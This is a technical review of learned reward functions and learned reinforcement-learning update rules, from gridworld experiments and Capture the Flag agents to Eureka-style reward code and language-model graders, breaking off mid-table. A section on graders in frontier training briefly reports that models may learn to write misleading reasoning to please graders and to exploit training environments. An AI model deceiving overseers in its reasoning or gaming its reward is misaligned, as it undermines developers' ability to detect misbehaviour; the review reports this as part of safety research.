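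Random ABC shows why it matters to maximise reward over a lifetime rather than a single episode. Object A gives a reward between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with all values in each range equally likely. An agent that maximises its reward in the current episode should go to C, which gives 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for A. But if the agent tries A and C once each and then keeps to the better one, it can expect about 0.40 in each later episode. Over 50 episodes it would collect about 19, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C. The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour. When Zheng and colleagues instead trained the reward function to increase the return of single episodes, it did worse in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC. Performance also dropped when the reward function received only the current step as input and not the lifetime so far.

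In Key-Box, the key had no task reward, and the objects moved to random places before every episode. Agents that learned from the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents that learned from the learned reward explored almost optimally. In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, even though the agent was still collecting the best object. This made the policy more random, and the agent adapted faster once the values changed. For those episodes, the learned reward ranked behaviours differently from the task reward, which a potential-based bonus cannot do in the long run.

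The ordinary agents in these comparisons started each lifetime from nothing, while the learned reward contained experience from a very large number of earlier lifetimes, so an advantage was to be expected. A fairer comparison is with a policy that the outer loop also trains on the whole family of tasks, and Zheng and colleagues tested two such methods. MAML learns initial policy parameters that can be adapted to a new task in a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts by using its memory of the lifetime so far. Agents with the learned reward overtook MAML but did worse than RL², although they eventually reached a similar level. The RL² policy could already move around the grid, while each agent with the learned reward had to learn this again.

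### What to do and how to do it

Zheng and colleagues argued that the learned reward has a different advantage because it should remain useful when the agent's body, actions or learning algorithm change. In their account, a reward function stores knowledge of what an agent should achieve, while a policy stores knowledge of how to act. The drawback is that a reward function affects behaviour only after the agent has learned from it, whereas a policy has an immediate effect.

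They tested this in Random ABC. In one version, they reversed the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. In another, they added four diagonal moves. They had trained the reward function with policy-gradient agents, and they also gave it to agents that used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action and acts on those values. The learned reward remained useful in all three cases. MAML and RL² did poorly with the reversed actions, and there was no way to apply their policies to the extra moves or to Q-learning.

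The result depends on the lifetime reward function scoring changes in the agent's state, not its choice of action. Its rewards therefore did not depend on which action moved the agent left. LIRPG's reward function took the action as an input, so it could have learned to reward "left" in a certain place. It would then have stored how to act, like the most flexible reward functions that Sorg and colleagues studied, and reversing the actions would have made it harmful. Whether a learned reward function describes a goal thus depends partly on its inputs.

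The comparison also favoured the learned reward because its agents learned from scratch with the reversed actions, while the transferred policies had already formed strong habits with the normal ones. If RL² had been trained on both versions, it might have learned to test which way "left" moves the agent at the start of each lifetime. A state-value function would also be a good competitor, since reversing the actions does not change which squares are worth reaching. Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward only with transferred policies, so their results do not show that rewards store this knowledge better than values. They stressed that they were not trying to show that rewards are the best place to store knowledge, and suggested that the best place depends on the task.

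### Treating the agent's learning as a black box

Meta-gradients require a lot of computation and memory, and they work only if the reward's effect on the policy is differentiable. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) avoids them by treating the reward function as an agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives out, and its own reward depends on how well the learning agent then performs. Ordinary PPO trains it, without any model of how the rewards change the learning agent's policy. This method is simpler and works with any kind of inner learning, but a meta-gradient may give a less noisy signal because it accounts for how the reward affects the policy.

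They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. For each problem, they trained the reward function on 50 variations with different positions, then tested it on 50 new ones. A new agent had only 4,000 steps to learn, split into eight attempts of 500. During these attempts, the reward function received only a sparse signal, which showed whether the agent had succeeded. Even so, agents trained on the learned rewards succeeded more often than agents trained on a detailed reward written by people. Agents that learned directly from the sparse signal made little or no progress.

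The method needs training tasks that resemble the later ones. In a harder test, Pappalardo and colleagues trained the reward function on ten kinds of problem, such as opening a window and pushing a puck, and then tested it on five other kinds, such as pulling a lever. The agents still improved, but they succeeded much less often than on the kinds of problem used in training. The outer loop also used the detailed hand-written rewards to train the reward function, so people still had to write these for the training tasks. Every update of the reward function used data from 30 complete training runs.

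Pappalardo and colleagues used the same method to learn an advantage function, which estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average action in that situation. Policy-gradient methods normally compute the advantage from rewards and values and use it to decide how strongly to reinforce the action. The learned advantages did slightly better than the learned rewards, but the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and on the ten kinds of training problem. With only three independently trained versions of each, this is modest evidence that the reward is not the only good part of the algorithm to learn, and that bypassing it may work at least as well.

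### Learning the whole update rule

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had already gone further in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They learned an entire update rule, which turns an agent's experience into changes to its parameters. Their rule, called LPG (learned policy gradient), is a recurrent network whose inputs include the reward, the probability of the action taken, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. In a standard algorithm these predictions would be values, but in LPG the outer loop determines what they represent. Although LPG was trained only on toy environments, it could also train agents to play Atari games at a level that Oh and colleagues described as non-trivial.

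Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) developed this approach on a much larger scale in a *Nature* paper on DiscoRL. Satinder Singh, who had worked on the optimal reward problem since its early days, was one of the authors. DiscoRL replaces the hand-written loss function, the quantity that training reduces, with a neural network called the meta-network. It works as follows:

1. A large population of agents acts in many different environments. Each agent produces a policy and a set of predictions, some of which have no predefined meaning.
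2. The meta-network takes in the predictions and the rewards from the environment, and defines the loss that each agent then reduces by changing its policy and predictions.
3. The outer loop measures how well the agents perform after these updates and computes a meta-gradient, which shows how to change the meta-network so that agents perform better.
4. After many rounds, the developers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents in environments that it has not encountered.

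The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first it is a useless learning rule. Each environment's reward function stays fixed. The outer loop uses the reward to identify which agents did well, and the meta-network takes it as an input. DiscoRL therefore learns how an agent should respond to reward but does not change how reward is defined.

Oh and colleagues trained a version called Disco57 on 57 Atari games. They tested it without further changes on ProcGen, which has games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, which has tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both to the training environments to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They reported that the discovered rules outperformed or were competitive with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks,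 and that performance improved as they added more varied and complex environments. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used to discover them. The tests on new environments are stronger evidence than the Atari scores, because the outer loop had optimised Disco57 on those games.

Part of DiscoRL's success came from predictions that do not correspond to ordinary values. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions carried information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and moments when the policy would become less certain. An intrinsic reward can also draw an agent's attention to such events, but DiscoRL does this inside the learning rule, without a separate reward function.

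### Work in 2026

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 with partners that were also learning, a situation it had not been trained for. They compared it mainly with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. In a short navigation task, the team using Disco103 improved its return by 1.07. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. Most of the apparent progress had therefore come from the partner or from habits that worked only for this pair. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, both with its own partner and in how much it improved with unfamiliar ones.

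In a simulated kitchen, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and collided with them less than half as often. So a rule discovered in single-agent environments can work in a quite different setting. The navigation result shows why a higher task reward does not always mean the agent itself has become more capable.

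*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) replaces the meta-gradient with a language model that writes learning rules as code. It adapts an earlier system, in which a language model evolved reward functions, to evolve complete update rules. The model changes a rule or combines two, and the rules that train the best agents survive. To encourage new ideas, the researchers banned standard ingredients such as learned value functions during the search. Testing each candidate rule required training 25 agents, and one generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors.

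Sygkounas and colleagues tested the two best rules on ten control tasks, after another search over each rule's internal settings. The better rule for each task beat the best standard algorithm on three tasks, tied on two and fell short on five. The evolved rules scored 248 on Swimmer, compared with 95 for the standard algorithm, but only 1,604 on Walker2d, compared with 4,595. The researchers acknowledged that the rules recombined known mechanisms and were not fundamentally new.

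Both evolved rules train the policy using plans made with a learned world model. One scores imagined futures by how controllable they are as well as how desirable. Nobody had specified the controllability objective, so a search over whole learning rules can reintroduce something like an intrinsic reward without a separate reward module.

### Whether a separate learned reward is still useful

In principle, a learned update rule can do everything that a learned reward can. LIRPG's agent adds a bonus to the task reward and then applies a policy gradient. A sufficiently flexible update rule with the same inputs could learn to do this, or something better. This is consistent with experiments, in which learned advantages slightly outperformed learned rewards on the robot arm and RL² outperformed learned rewards in the gridworlds. Research has also moved towards other parts of the algorithm. Goldie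 and colleagues compared methods for learning an optimiser, a term in PPO's loss function and the whole of LPG, but did not include a learned reward function.

However, the inputs sometimes differ. Oh and colleagues describe DiscoRL's loss as depending on the agent's predictions and rewards. This helps the rule transfer between environments with completely different observations and actions, but it leaves no obvious place to store a fact such as "a key opens the boxes", which the lifetime reward function in Key-Box did store. A learned reward may therefore still help a developer with a family of similar tasks and many different agents, such as robots with different bodies that do the same job. If the agents are all alike, a pretrained policy is the more natural choice, because it can use its earlier training from the first step.

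None of these studies compares agents trained under a rule like DiscoRL with and without a learned reward, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain. A learned reward does, however, face a harder comparison than it did in 2018, when it had to improve on a hand-designed algorithm with default settings. It now has to improve on algorithms that an outer loop has already optimised, and by enough to justify another network and another set of parameters to tune.

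A fixed reward function provides less reassurance about what an advanced system will aim at if the update rule is learned. The designers can still read the reward function, but the meta-network determines which behaviours that reward strengthens. The outer loop checks the results only in the training environments, so elsewhere the rule could favour behaviour that was only correlated with high task reward during training, as a learned intrinsic reward could. The rule may also be harder to inspect than a learned reward. Zheng and colleagues could plot the learned reward for each path through a gridworld and see that it favoured A, then C, then the better of the two. A meta-network adjusts a policy and many predictions that have no defined meaning, so no single number shows what it encourages. Rules written as code are easier to read, and Goldie and colleagues found that language models can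 discover effective ones from relatively few trials if the search starts from a good algorithm.

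## The Capture the Flag agents

The AI laboratory DeepMind used learned rewards to train agents that beat strong human players at Capture the Flag, a mode of the commercial first-person shooter Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues described the agents in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), and the journal *Science* published the work in 2019. The method copies the reward settings of agents that win, with small random changes, and drops those of agents that lose, so it needs no gradient for the reward function.

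In Capture the Flag, two teams try to capture each other's flag as many times as they can in five minutes. A player scores by touching the flag in the opponents' base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The agents trained in teams of two on randomly generated maps. Each agent saw only the image on its own screen and chose one of 540 actions 15 times a second.

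### Two loops

Each game produces one result after about 4,500 actions, so the result alone is a poor guide to which actions helped. Quake also awards points during play. Jaderberg and colleagues distinguished 13 events and gave every agent its own weights, w, one for each event. The table below groups these events. It shows their points in Quake's default scoring, which served as the hand-set reward in the comparisons, and the initial sign of each learned weight.

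| Event | Hand-set reward | Starting sign of the learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| The agent tags an opponent who does not | 1 | + |
| The agent picks up or returns a flag | 1 each | + |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag | 0 | − |
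| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | 0 | − |

In the inner loop, each agent uses reinforcement learning to find a policy π that maximises its own weighted events:

J_inner(π) = E[w(e₀) + γw(e₁) + γ²w(e₂) + …]

Here eₜ is whatever event occurs at step t, and most steps have none. The outer loop looks for the weights that lead to the most wins:

J_outer(w) = P(the agent's team wins, given the policy it learned from w)

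The outer loop used population-based training, which also adjusted ordinary settings such as the learning rate. Thirty agents trained together, playing with and against each other. From time to time, the program used the ratings of two agents to estimate which would win. The agent expected to lose then copied the other's network, reward weights and training settings. Each copied weight or setting had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by a fifth, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again. About half of all copies therefore left all 13 reward weights unchanged, and a weight needed four upward moves to double.

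This takes much less computation than training a new agent from scratch for every candidate reward. It also guards against a common failure of hand-written bonuses. An agent that collected points for picking up flags but seldom won would soon have its reward weights replaced by a better agent's. However, the method gives only a rough indication of which weights are good. If an agent wins because of its network, the loser copies its reward weights too, whether or not they helped. Jaderberg and colleagues also named the greediness of population-based training as a limitation. It favours whatever wins now, so it can discard a reward that would have led to better play later.

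The reward weights changed a good deal over the 450,000 games of training. Early on, the agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing their flag both doubled. Towards the end, the agents also spent more time defending their own base, which is consistent with the higher penalty.

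### Results against people

Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and mixed them at random with agents, as teammates and as opponents. The players could not communicate and did not know which of the others were agents. On average, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported Elo ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for the strong human players and 1050 for the average ones. Elo is a scale from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. This version adds teammates' ratings together, so two agents should beat two strong players in about 97 per cent of games.

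Two professional games testers, who were allowed to communicate, then practised as a team against a fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours they won only 25 per cent of games on random maps and drew another 6 per cent. But on one complicated map that stayed the same, they won consistently after six hours. They mapped the routes the agents usually took and coordinated their attacks to avoid them. The agents had stopped learning and could not adapt.

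Some of the agents' advantage came from accuracy and speed. They hit their target with 80 per cent of their tags, compared with 48 per cent for humans, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. In a follow-up described in *Capture the Flag* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21 per cent of games against these agents, so fast reactions alone do not explain the result.

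### How much the learned reward contributed

Agents that received only a reward for winning or losing learned nothing. Agents that trained against copies of themselves with the hand-set reward learned, but levelled off below strong human players. The full system performed much better than both. But it also had a population of varied opponents, automatic tuning of its training settings, an external memory and a network that worked at two speeds, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the learned reward.

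The supplement to the 2018 paper describes a cleaner test. Two of the versions had the population, the automatic tuning and the simpler network, but one used the hand-set reward and the other used evolved rewards. The researchers tested all the versions on "fetch", a variant without opponents in which two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they can. None of the agents in the table had trained on fetch.

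| Version | Flags per match | Added in this version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with hand-set reward | 9 | – |
| Population with hand-set reward | 14 | Population and automatic tuning |
| Population with learned reward | 23 | Learned reward |
| Full agent | 37 | Two-speed network and memory |

The learned reward added 9 flags, about a third of the total improvement of 28, while the new network and memory added half. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. They did not report results for the full agent with a hand-set reward, so the learned reward may have mattered more or less in the finished system. Fetch also tests only how well agents find their way and work together, while much of the change in the weights concerned defence and tagging.

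The hand-set reward was also a weak baseline. It was the game's own scoring system, which Quake's designers had written for a scoreboard, although Jaderberg and colleagues called it hand-tuned. It gave points for only six of the 13 events and had no penalties. The learned weights started with a value for all 13, five of them negative, so some of the gain may have come from this wider starting set rather than from later learning. The paper doesn't include a test of this in which agents train with the starting weights frozen. It also doesn't include a run in which new agents train on the frozen final weights, which would show whether it matters that the reward changes during training.

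Short foresight also explains the failure of the agents that learned only from winning, and it is a simpler explanation than a need for learned rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.99. At 15 steps a second, this makes an agent look about seven seconds ahead, and a win one minute away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value. Any reward that arrived during play would have helped such an agent. The learned reward made up for the short foresight, as learned rewards did for the planners with shallow search.

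### Who chose the goals

Before training began, the researchers listed the events that would count and settled which were good and which were bad. The outer loop adjusted only how much each listed event was worth. It could not add an event, and because it changed each weight by a fifth of its value at a time, it could not turn a reward into a penalty or a penalty into a reward. In their 2019 article, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that the learned rewards allow agents to "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag", but capturing a flag was already on the researchers' list, and Quake's scoring gave it the most points.

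The agents found strategies that nobody had described to them, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. These strategies were part of the policy, not the reward function, which had no entry for waiting. The agents also didn't pick explicit subgoals and reward themselves for reaching them.

The weights can still produce a goal that differs from winning. An agent with a large reward for picking up flags gets that reward even in a game its team is certain to lose. Such differences last only if they don't make the agent lose too many matches, because the outer loop selects for wins. This check worked well in Capture the Flag because every game has a clear winner and the agents could play hundreds of thousands of games.

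The system also provides little evidence of planning towards a learned reward. The agents had no model of the game that they could use to search ahead. Their networks took observations and the previous step's reward as inputs and output actions directly. The ablations did not test whether such networks do something like planning internally.

### What later game-playing systems did

DeepMind used the method again in simulated football. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a population of players evolved its reward weights along with its training settings. Early in training, the penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero, so the players learned mainly from scoring. The evolved reward was therefore quite different from the real objective for a time, since conceding a goal affects the score difference as much as scoring one. A learned reward can evidently be useful at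 one stage of training even when it describes the task poorly.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, used a similar arrangement of two loops to train players with realistic bodies and 56 joint movements to control. But these players also relied heavily on earlier training. They first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and the skills from these drills guided their exploration in full matches. These skills could provide much of the guidance that the Capture the Flag agents got from their reward weights.

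The two most prominent game-playing systems of the period did not use evolved rewards. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues rewarded it with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. In some games it also received a reward, set by a fixed formula, for following a strategy taken from a human player's game.

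AlphaStar could learn from such a sparse signal because it had first learned to imitate human games, which alone placed it above 84 per cent of players. Vinyals and colleagues, including Jaderberg, cited the earlier method as a way to deal with delayed rewards. They still trained many agents together, but used the population to supply opponents that exposed each other's weaknesses. The resources needed to train a population therefore cannot be the whole reason they dropped evolved rewards.

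OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, had a detailed reward function written by hand. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the team wrote it at the start from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes when new versions of the game came out. They found that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well. The function covered 21 results, including a reward of 5 for a win and 0.006 for each unit of gold. Some rewards partly offset others. Killing an enemy hero, for example, had a reward of −0.6 because the gold and experience it brought were already worth so much.

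The developers also changed the reward during training, on a schedule they chose. At first each hero kept most of the reward for its own actions, and the developers gradually increased the share that all five heroes split. Berner and colleagues found that starting with mostly individual rewards made early learning less noisy. People who knew the game could write such a schedule by hand, though evolution might also have found one. OpenAI Five was also a single training run that lasted ten months, and running 30 agents of that size side by side, as in Capture the Flag, would have taken far more compute.

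A smaller experiment used only the reward for the final result and lengthened the agent's horizon from three minutes to an hour. The agent learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-coded program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. In Capture the Flag, agents rewarded only for winning had learned nothing. The longer horizon is a plausible reason for the different outcomes, although the two experiments differ in many other ways. The horizon is set by the discount factor, which is far easier to change than a reward function is to evolve.

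Writing rewards by hand still has drawbacks. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a football system whose developers wrote a different set of rewards for each style of play, such as pressing opponents or defending, and trained a separate population on each. The resulting teams played in varied ways but were not always strong, and the developers said that tuning the rewards for sophisticated play was extremely hard and took a lot of computation. They used the populations to find good policies for each set of rewards, but people still wrote the rewards.

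## Language models that write or supply the reward

Language models can now do much of the work that people did when they wrote rewards by hand for football and Dota 2. In robotics, language models write reward functions as code. When developers train a language model, another model often grades its answers. Some methods replace that grade with the trained model's own confidence or with the agreement among its answers.

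These methods differ from training in which an ordinary program checks the model's work. The program can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or run unit tests, which check that the model's code gives the right output for chosen inputs. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It is a useful baseline for the other methods because the check stays the same as the model improves.

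### How Eureka writes reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, took up the optimal reward problem with GPT-4 as the designer. The user supplies a short description of the task, the simulator's source code without any reward function, and a fitness function F that measures success, such as a robot's forward speed. The search then repeats five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
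2. A new policy learns from each candidate, using PPO.
3. F scores the trained policies.
4. A program summarises how F and each term of the best reward function changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads that reward function and the summary, and writes 16 new candidates.

In one example, GPT-4 wrote reward functions for turning an object in a robot hand. The first had one term for the object's orientation and one for the distance between the fingertips and the object. In later versions, GPT-4 made the orientation term more sensitive, changed the distance formula and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

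Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, or 400 training runs per task. They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and compared its reward functions with those the tasks' designers had written. They reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent seems to include ties, because in their more detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 in the other, a total of 24 out of 29.

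The PPO settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmark's developers had tuned them for those rewards. The number of attempts probably favoured Eureka, because although human reward designers also work by trial and error, few would train 400 policies for one task. A fairer test would give the same number of runs to an automatic search over the weights in the human reward function.

Two ablations show that GPT-4's success depended on feedback as well as the number of attempts. GPT-4 did better with two rounds of 16 candidates, with feedback in between, than with 32 written at once. The average score on the first set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent when GPT-4 saw only the fitness scores and not the history of each reward term.

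Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that performed much better had a negative correlation. As with potential-based bonuses, two rewards can give different numbers at each step and still express the same goal. An experiment with a simulated humanoid that had to run gave clearer evidence of a difference in goals. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with written comments from a person, then showed videos to 20 other people. A large majority preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower, to that of the agent trained with the original best reward. The fitness function had left out something people cared about, and a search that maximised that function would not have supplied it.

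### Later searches over reward code

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies a predefined performance measure as a hidden requirement of Eureka. Eureka's main successors keep this requirement but change how the search uses earlier attempts. Eureka passes on only the best reward function from the last round, so a bad round can lose a good design.

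*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranged all the attempts in a tree and chose which to develop by Monte Carlo tree search, the method the Atari planner used to choose its moves. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stored reward terms separately, so that it could keep a useful term even if the function it first appeared in failed.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, introduced R²E, which had the best average result on each of the 14 tasks in their tests, although they did not compare it with MLREF. R²E keeps the five best reward functions found so far and asks a language model to change them in three ways: by trying unusual designs, making small repairs to the current best, or combining two good functions. Most of the early requests are for unusual designs, and the system stops asking for them by the end of the search. R²E and its competitors each tested 80 candidates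 per search and used the same language model, Qwen3-Max.

Chang and colleagues scaled the scores for six tasks so that 0 is the result of training on the success measure alone and 1 is the result of training on the human reward. The last column below is calculated from their scores for every task except one, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

| Reward function | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
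|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The human reward for the cabinet task had a raw score of only 0.12, compared with 1.00 for R²E, so this task alone counts as an eightfold improvement. On the other five tasks, R²E's advantage over human designers averages about a third, which is still substantial but takes a long search. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the best reward after 48 candidates scored 5.8, below the human reward's 6.3. R²E reached 7.3 after 80 candidates and 8.0 in a larger search with 120.

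The ranking of the methods is less certain than their advantage over people. MLREF had the best average on both groups of tasks in its own tests, but it came first on only four of seven tasks in one group and two of ten in the other. In the second group, Liu and colleagues found that RF-Agent had an average success rate of 65.1 per cent, slightly below Eureka's 66.4 per cent. The language model may matter more than the search. In tests on three tasks, removing the store of reward terms reduced MLREF's performance to 73 per cent of the full system's, while replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o reduced it to 41 per cent.

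Researchers still use the original loop as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small version in which GPT-6 Astra writes two candidate reward functions in each of two rounds. As in Eureka and R²E, each candidate is used to train a policy from scratch, so the reward never changes while an agent is learning. The outer loop improves the reward between training runs and uses a fixed measure of success to choose which version to keep.

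### Models that grade answers

Robots in a simulator have measurable speeds and positions. No such measure exists for the quality of an essay or of medical advice, so developers use a model to judge it. In reward modelling, they train this model to predict human choices. A general language model can also judge quality if developers describe what to look for in its prompt.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model using the grades it gave its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written instructions, answers and example gradings. In each round, the model wrote new instructions and several answers to each, then graded the answers out of five according to a fixed prompt. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest-graded one for each instruction. The updated model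 wrote and graded the data for the next round.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model won 9.9 per cent of comparisons before self-rewarding began, 15.4 per cent after one round and 20.4 per cent after two. When grading pairs of answers, its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent, so the reward became somewhat more accurate as the model learned from it.

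However, the average answer grew from about 1,100 characters to about 2,550, and judges of this kind tend to favour long answers. Some of the measured gain may reflect a preference for length that the training and testing judges share. Human ratings of answers of equal length would separate this effect from real improvement. Two rounds are also too few to show whether such a loop keeps improving.

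A rubric makes the judge's task more definite. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a strong language model write a checklist for each question, based on a reference answer. For a medical question, one item might require the answer to mention an urgent symptom. A smaller model then judged whether an answer met each item. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets item j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the item's weight, the reward is

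r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

An answer that meets items with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2 earns 0.8. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Their best version scored roughly 30 per cent higher than a model trained on a judge's single overall grade. Giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for one score worked at least as well as the weighted sum, so the gain came mainly from telling the judge what a good answer to the question contains. Both methods used a model as judge, so the comparison supports rubrics over vaguer grading but does not test them against human graders.

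The judge in that study stayed fixed, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, kept updating its judge while training Kimi K2, according to the model's technical report (2025). The judge was a version of the model itself, and it compared pairs of answers to open-ended tasks against written rubrics. The developers updated it with results from tasks whose answers a program could check. The idea is that practice in recognising correct mathematics and code will also improve its judgement of other work. Moonshot AI also used many other training methods, so the model's overall scores don't isolate the effect of updating the judge.

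### Graders in frontier training

OpenAI uses language models as graders in its reinforcement learning. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes these graders as models that read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward. The review concerns training in which some graders also accidentally received the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers read this reasoning to detect misbehaviour, but a model may learn to write misleading reasoning if a grader rewards reasoning that looks good. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the accident.

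In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and to tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the guidelines also recommend that developers be able to trace every use of a model later found to be misaligned, including its use as a grader, so that they can undo the effects.

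These recommendations show that model-judged rewards already matter in frontier training. These rewards are also less settled than a fixed formula, because developers tune the grader when they discover an exploit. But under OpenAI's guidelines, people do this tuning, so the guidelines are not evidence that the model under training revises its own reward. They also include no comparison of performance with and without graders.

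### Rewards from a model's own confidence

Graders and checked answers both need information from outside the model. Several groups in 2025 tried to do without it. Most of them used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

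If one of four answers receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the rewarded answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), keeps this algorithm and uses the model's certainty as the reward. At each step of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and averages the result over the n tokens of the answer:

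r = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

Here U is the uniform distribution, pᵢ is the model's distribution at token i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. An answer gets a higher reward if the model was more confident at each token.

The researchers used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset without using the answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent. Ordinary GRPO with checked answers reached 63.6 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test unrelated to the training problems, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while the model trained with checked mathematics answers scored 8.5 per cent.

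A plausible explanation is that the base model could already solve some problems on some attempts, and that its correct attempts were often the more confident ones. Rewarding confidence then made correct attempts more common. This would work only as long as more confident answers are also more likely to be correct.

### Models that write their own problems

Absolute Zero, also from 2025, removes the human-written problems instead. One model both proposes and solves the problems. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. As solver, it gets two of the three (program, input and output) and must work out the third. The interpreter checks the answer, so the solver's reward is verifiable.

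The proposer's reward for a problem is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on that problem, except that the reward is 0 if the solver never succeeds. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a problem solved in one of eight attempts and 0.125 for one solved in seven of eight. As the solver improves, problems that once brought high rewards bring low ones, so the proposer has to find harder problems.

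R-Zero (2025) goes further and does without the interpreter. A challenger model writes mathematics problems, and a solver, which starts as a copy of the same model, answers each several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with it, the challenger's basic reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

This is highest when half the answers agree, and writing similar problems incurs a penalty. The two models train in turn, with a new set of problems for each round. The table gives the three methods' main results as percentages.

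| Method | Model | Test | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 with checked answers |
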